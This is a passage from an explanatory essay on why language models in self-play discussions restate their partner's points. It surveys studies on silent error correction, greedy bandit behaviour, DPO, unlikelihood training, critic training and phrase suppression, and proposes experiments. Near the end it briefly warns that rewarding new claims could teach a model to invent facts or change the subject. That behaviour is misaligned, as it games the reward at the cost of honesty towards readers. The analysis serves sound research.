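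An echo is simpler to define than a sonnet, and a model can delete a restated sentence without composing anything. Some models in the tool-call tests were also better at correcting errors than at noticing them. This explanation would be wrong if a model nearly always produced a reply that was not an echo once someone had marked the restated sentences for it.

### Recognition may come too late

Criticism of a draft may not change how the model writes its next message. The weights stay fixed during a conversation, so if the program discards the criticism, the model starts that message with the same tendencies as before. Revising the draft may still help, because it leaves one fewer echo in the transcript for the model to imitate.

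A model may register a fault before it has finished writing. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, looked for signs of error detection inside four models that write out their working before they answer. They inserted a mistake such as 3 + 4 = 6 into the working and let the model continue. On school-level arithmetic problems, in 55 to 78 percent of cases, the three DeepSeek-R1 models carried the mistake through to the end of their working but still gave the right final answer. They openly corrected it in fewer than 6 percent.

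The models might have ignored their working and solved the problem again. But the pattern persisted when the researchers hid the question, and also when they made the answer begin with a reference to the working. They then averaged the models' internal activations over the answers that followed a mistake and subtracted the average for ordinary answers. Adding the resulting list of numbers, v, to the activations changed how well the models corrected errors:

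new activation = old activation + α × v

Qwen3 4B's accuracy on the problems with inserted mistakes rose from 77 percent to nearly 90 percent with α at 1, and fell to just above 50 percent with α at −1.

If something similar happens with echoes, a model could have an internal signal that it is repeating its partner while it is still writing. That would be the best reason to doubt that recognition always comes late. However, Phan and colleagues found that silent correction almost disappeared when the mistakes were the models' own. DeepSeek-R1 8B reached a wrong conclusion in its working on 17.5 percent of the original problems and still gave the right answer on 1.9 percent, so it corrected about one failure in nine. The other models did no better. An echo is probably more like these natural mistakes, since a model would rarely write 3 + 4 = 6 but assigns a high probability to its partner's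 points.

A discussion program could test whether criticism of an echo has to stay in the context to reduce later echoes. It would keep the criticism there for the next turn in half of the discussions and remove it in the other half, with the same revised message in both. If echoes became equally rare in both halves, the criticism didn't need to stay, but if they remained equally common, keeping it wasn't enough.

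### "I tend to echo" may be a learned sentence

A model's training text probably contains many complaints that chatbots repeat what people tell them. A model that writes "I tend to echo" may therefore be repeating a common description of chatbots. The description can be true and still have little effect on the model's next message.

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, found that a model can even ignore a conclusion it has just reached. They used a game in which a player presses one of several buttons 50 times, and each button has a different average reward that the player has to discover. One good strategy, called upper confidence bound (UCB), gives each button a score:

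score = average reward so far + a bonus that is larger for buttons the player has tried less

The player then presses the button with the highest score. The researchers told Gemma 2 27B to write out this strategy, calculate the scores and act on them. Its working identified the right button 87 percent of the time. When the working was right, the model still pressed that button only 21 percent of the time, and 58 percent of the time it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried (the paper's introduction gives 64 percent).

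Having the correct conclusion in its context, a few lines above the choice, was not enough to make Gemma 2 act on it. Still, the model had to work through a page of calculations to reach that conclusion, and an instruction to avoid echoing would be far simpler to apply. Gemma 2 is also a 2024 model, and the statement it failed to act on was about buttons, not its own habits.

Words in the context clearly can change what models write, which is the main reason to doubt this explanation. A ban in the prompt made models much better at Taboo, and a hostile instruction greatly reduced agreement in debates. But both were instructions, whereas "I tend to echo" describes a speaker who echoes. A model that continues the text consistently might even echo more after writing that sentence.

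We could test this by inserting "I tend to echo", "I tend to raise new points" or an unrelated remark at the same place in otherwise identical discussions. If "I tend to echo" reliably reduced echoing on its own, it would have more influence than this explanation allows. We could also ask many models to estimate how often they and the other models echo, then compare the estimates with measured rates. If each model estimated its own rate more accurately than the other models did, its answer would contain some information about itself.

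### The criticised draft is still there to copy

When speaker B revises its reply about the four-day week, its context contains A's message, B's restatement of it and perhaps a criticism that quotes the restatement. With that criticism, the claim about childcare appears three times. Text already in the context is more likely to recur, so asking B to remove the repetition could make B more likely to repeat the claim.

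The most recent text may influence a model's reply the most. Blevins and colleagues compared models' replies with each earlier turn of a conversation. On one measure, the overlap rose sharply, relative to people's, at the turn just before the reply. In a revision, the most recent text is the draft or the criticism. But the models in the study were answering a partner and had no rejected draft to work from.

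Schmied and colleagues tested the effect of repetition more directly by filling the history of the button game with up to 100 presses of one button. Gemma 2 2B chose the most frequent button 96 percent of the time, even if its reward was low. The 27B version chose it 14 percent of the time, close to the 10 percent expected from random choice among ten buttons. Copying a rejected draft may therefore be mainly a weakness of small models, although repeating a one-word action is much simpler than restating an argument.

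Copying can't be the full explanation either, because the AI tutor that taught Hegel could rewrite almost everything and still draw another objection. To measure how much the draft matters, a program could hide it and give the model only A's message and a list of points to avoid. If the model echoed as often as it did with the draft visible, the draft would not be the cause. The list still mentions those points, so in another group of trials the model should make a fresh attempt with neither a draft nor a list.

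### The model may have nothing else to say

In self-play, both speakers have the same knowledge and often the same documents. If speaker A has already made the points the model produces most readily, speaker B has fewer good ones left. B may correctly recognise that its draft adds nothing and still have nothing new to replace it with.

Excess similarity should be near zero if B would have made A's points anyway, and clearly positive if B is copying them.

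The button game offers some support. Schmied and colleagues tried several ways to make their models explore, and having the model try every button at the start worked best. With this change, Gemma 2 27B did nearly as well as the UCB strategy. It chose well once it had the information, so much of its earlier failure came from not gathering it.

Phan and colleagues saw only modest gains when they amplified error detection on ordinary problems. DeepSeek-R1 8B's scores on a difficult school mathematics competition, for instance, did not change. The researchers suspect that wrong answers there come more from missing knowledge than from poor checking, though they did not test this separately.

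In an open discussion, however, a model rarely runs out of relevant knowledge. B did come up with school lunches, and it could probably list a dozen other consequences of a four-day week if someone asked. It may be stopping at the obvious points. A model seems more likely to run out when the question is narrow, the speakers share a short document, or the discussion has gone on for a long time.

To test whether models echo because they lack material, we could have each one privately list every relevant point it can before the discussion starts. If model B later echoes model A while B's list still contains good points that nobody has made, B had other material to use. We could also give B a document that A hasn't seen. If B still restated A and ignored the document, a lack of material would be a poor explanation.

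### Turning recognised echoes into training data

Recognition can have a lasting effect if developers use it to change the model's weights. They could do this in three steps:

1. Collect discussions and find the echoes by measuring new-content share, with people checking a sample.
2. Pair each echo with a better reply to the same context, which could come from a person, another model or the best of many attempts by the same model.
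3. Train the model to make the better reply more likely and the echo less likely.

A common method for the last step is direct preference optimisation (DPO). It compares the probabilities p in the model being trained with the probabilities p₀ in the original model:

loss = −log σ(β × [log(p(better) / p₀(better)) − log(p(echo) / p₀(echo))])

Here σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the method penalises moving away from the original model. The loss falls as the better reply becomes more probable relative to the echo.

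Training would make echoing less likely from the first token, without depending on a criticism that arrives late, a sentence about the model's habits, or a revision with the old draft in view. It could also make it easier for the model to write a better reply, provided the training examples are replies the model is capable of producing.

The model can learn from any difference between the two replies in a pair. If the echo is B's five-sentence message and the better reply is one sentence long, the model may learn to be brief instead. If none of the better replies acknowledges the other speaker, it may learn to be curt. The developers should therefore match the replies in each pair for length and tone, and include pairs in which the better reply repeats something useful.

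*Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation* (2025) describes a similar precaution for a narrower habit. When people mention something repeatedly, they tend to shorten or adapt how they refer to it. The method finds such repeated mentions in television scripts and uses them to build pairs that discourage a model from repeating the earlier wording. A second set of pairs trains the model to keep the full description at first mention, because a new listener needs it. An echo dataset could likewise include a second set in which an agent has to repeat a payment amount before sending the money.

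### Earlier training against copying

Developers were trying to train echoes out of chatbots before current language models existed. *Avoiding Echo-Responses in a Retrieval-Based Conversation System* (Fedorenko, Smetanin and Rodichev, 2017) describes a chatbot that chose its replies from a stored collection by scoring how well each one matched the user's message. It was trained to give high scores to real pairs of tweets and replies, and low scores to mismatched pairs.

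A message and its reply usually share a subject, so the system learned to prefer replies that resemble the message, and the closest match is the message itself. It might answer "What is the purpose of living?" with "What is the purpose of existence?" Fedorenko and colleagues called this echoing. To correct it, they included the user's own message among the wrong replies during training.

The table compares three ways of choosing the wrong replies. "Hard" ones are those the system had scored highly. The first row gives the average position of the user's own message among the candidates. Position 0 is the top, so a higher number means less echoing.

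| | Random wrong replies | Hard wrong replies | Hard wrong replies, including the user's message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the user's own message | 0.9 | 0.49 | 19.43 |
| Average precision in finding the right reply | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| Right reply among the top ten | 45% | 54% | 53% |

Hard examples alone made the echoing slightly worse, so the training also had to include echoes labelled as wrong. The improvement is smaller than it looks. The 509 test pairs gave around 1,000 candidates, so a message in position 19 was still near the top. Filtering exact copies out of the first system's results also raised its precision to 0.16, almost as high as the new training did. However, the filter couldn't remove paraphrases, many of which the trained system avoided in the examples.

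A model that writes its own replies needs a different method, since it has no list of candidates to rank. Li, Roller and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training*, penalised copying as the model generated text. Ordinary training rewards a model for giving a high probability to the words a person wrote. They added a penalty for each generated token that belonged to a sequence already in the context:

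penalty for a copied token = −log(1 − p(token))

total loss = ordinary loss + α × sum of the penalties

The penalty would be 2.3 if the model gave a copied token a probability of 0.9, but only 0.1 at a probability of 0.1. α controls how much weight training gives this penalty relative to imitating people.

In chats between invented characters, the penalties cut the share of word sequences copied from the context from 11.3 to 3.5 percent. The table shows a harder case, conversations in which one speaker had passages from Wikipedia. The last column measures how many words the model's reply shared with the reply a person had written.

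| | Sequences copied from the context | Sequences repeated within the reply | Match with the person's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.160 | 0.001 | – |
| Ordinary training | 0.441 | 0.014 | 0.368 |
| Penalty for copying the context | 0.229 | 0.037 | 0.346 |
| Penalties for both kinds of repetition | 0.313 | 0.009 | 0.358 |

When Li, Roller and colleagues penalised only copying from the context, the model repeated itself more within its replies. Penalising both reduced this repetition, but the model copied more from the context than it did under the copying penalty alone. The copying figures also include text taken from the Wikipedia passages, so they don't measure how often the model echoed its partner. The penalty also couldn't detect paraphrases.

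People copied 16 percent of their sequences in these conversations, so a model that never copied would also have been unlike them. The researchers had people compare answers from different models, but for repetition they tested only the version penalised for repeating its own words. It therefore isn't clear whether people preferred replies that copied less from the context.

### Training a model to criticise

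Developers might also train a model to recognise echoes, hoping that this improves its writing. Coding experiments by Ruan and colleagues suggest that a small amount of this kind of training can help. They rewarded a small model for writing working programs on some problems and for correctly judging another model's programs on others. Across a set of coding tests, the model averaged 45.7 with no judging, 47.2 with judging on 20 percent of the problems, and 46.2 with judging on 50 percent.

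When trained only on judging, the model averaged just 44.5, slightly below the 44.8 it had scored before any of this training. A model trained only to label echoes might similarly learn to recognise them without producing fewer of them. The differences are small, and Ruan and colleagues used one of the coding tests to choose which version of the model to keep, which probably inflates its scores a little. The model trained on the 20 percent mix also did better on logic puzzles, averaging 52.8 compared with 48.8 without judging, so the benefit wasn't limited to code.

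It also matters what the critic is rewarded for. Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, trained critics according to whether their criticism led to a better revision. For each criticism, another model wrote five revisions, and a judge compared each revision with the original reply:

usefulness of a criticism = average score of its revisions

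The researchers compared rewarding the critic for successful revisions with the more obvious approach of training it towards criticisms that a judge liked. A revision scored 1 if the judge preferred it, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if the judge preferred the original. On dialogue tasks with a Llama 2 7B critic, the revisions averaged 83.5% before training, 79.2% after training towards well-liked criticisms and 90.4% after training with rewards for successful revisions.

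A criticism can therefore look good without improving the revision. When a reply echoes the previous speaker, "this reply could engage more deeply" may sound thoughtful, but "cut the first four sentences and develop the point about lunches" is more useful. Training could reward the critic when its criticism leads to a revision with more relevant new claims. Rewarding it for revisions that judges prefer overall would be risky, because judges may like a well-written echo. Yu and colleagues trained only the critic, so a discussion program that used their method would still need to run the critic on every turn.

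### Suppressing stock phrases

Some echoes can be recognised by phrases such as "You're right that" or "So the real question is". *Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to remove phrases that models overuse in creative writing. Gemma 3 12B, for example, used the name "Elara" about 85,000 times as often as people do.

Their first tool checks the text as the model writes it. When a banned phrase appears, the program goes back to the phrase's first token, lowers that token's probability and chooses again. This removes the phrases very reliably but makes writing 69 to 96 percent slower. The researchers therefore train the model on the places where the program had to go back. If the model was about to continue "Once upon a time, Princess" with "Elara", the training lowers the probability of that name and raises the probability of several alternatives, such as "Nadia" and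 "Freya". It also penalises changes to the probabilities of all other words.

On Gemma 3 12B, this training method removed 83 to 92 percent of the banned patterns and kept writing quality within 1 percent of the original model's. DPO removed 80 to 82 percent but lowered quality by 6 to 15 points out of 100. Scores on mathematics and general knowledge fell by at most 3 percent with the new method and by 2 to 5 percent with DPO. So how a model learns from a pair can influence the side effects as much as the choice of examples does.

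However, the method depends on a fixed list of phrases, and the words in an echo change with every message. A program could add the partner's latest phrases to the list before each turn, which should catch many verbatim echoes. But it would miss paraphrases and could stop a speaker from quoting a claim to rebut it. Removing "You're right that" may also leave the restatement that follows, and readers would lose one of the easier ways to notice that restatement.

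### Side effects, and what training cannot supply

Training against repetition could make a model worse at acknowledging what others have said, though the effect need not be severe. After Fedorenko and colleagues trained their chatbot against echoes, "Hello" was still among its top three replies to "Hello". But a greeting is an easy case, so developers would also need to check that a trained model still identifies the claim it is answering when there are several.

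Rewarding a model for making new claims could teach it to change the subject or invent facts. Schmied and colleagues gave a model an extra point during training whenever it pressed a button it hadn't tried, and the share of buttons it explored rose from 50 to 70 percent. Any untried button in that game might be the best one, but most claims that nobody has made in a discussion are irrelevant to it. A reward for new claims would therefore have to depend on relevance and accuracy as well as novelty.

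Training may also work least well where repetition has already built up. When the history contained up to ten repeats, training on the game's ordinary rewards alone reduced how often Gemma 2 2B chose the most frequent button from 70 to 35 percent. With many more repeats, the model still favoured that button. Similarly, a model that seldom echoes at the start of a discussion could begin to do so after thirty messages repeating one claim.

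None of these methods gives a speaker information that its partner lacks. Training on examples that pair an echo with a better reply can teach a model to look past the obvious points, but if both speakers are copies of that model, both have learned to do this. Training might lead B to raise school lunches instead of restating the savings on buses. It would also make A more likely to raise school lunches first. If the training keeps rewarding new claims after the model has run out of sound ones, it may teach the model to make claims up.

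A speaker with nothing new to say needs a source of material, such as a document the other speaker hasn't read, a search tool or the result of a calculation. For example, a program could give A the district's budget and B the results of a survey of parents, so that each has something to tell the other. Without such a source, training can at most make the model more likely to write "I have nothing to add".
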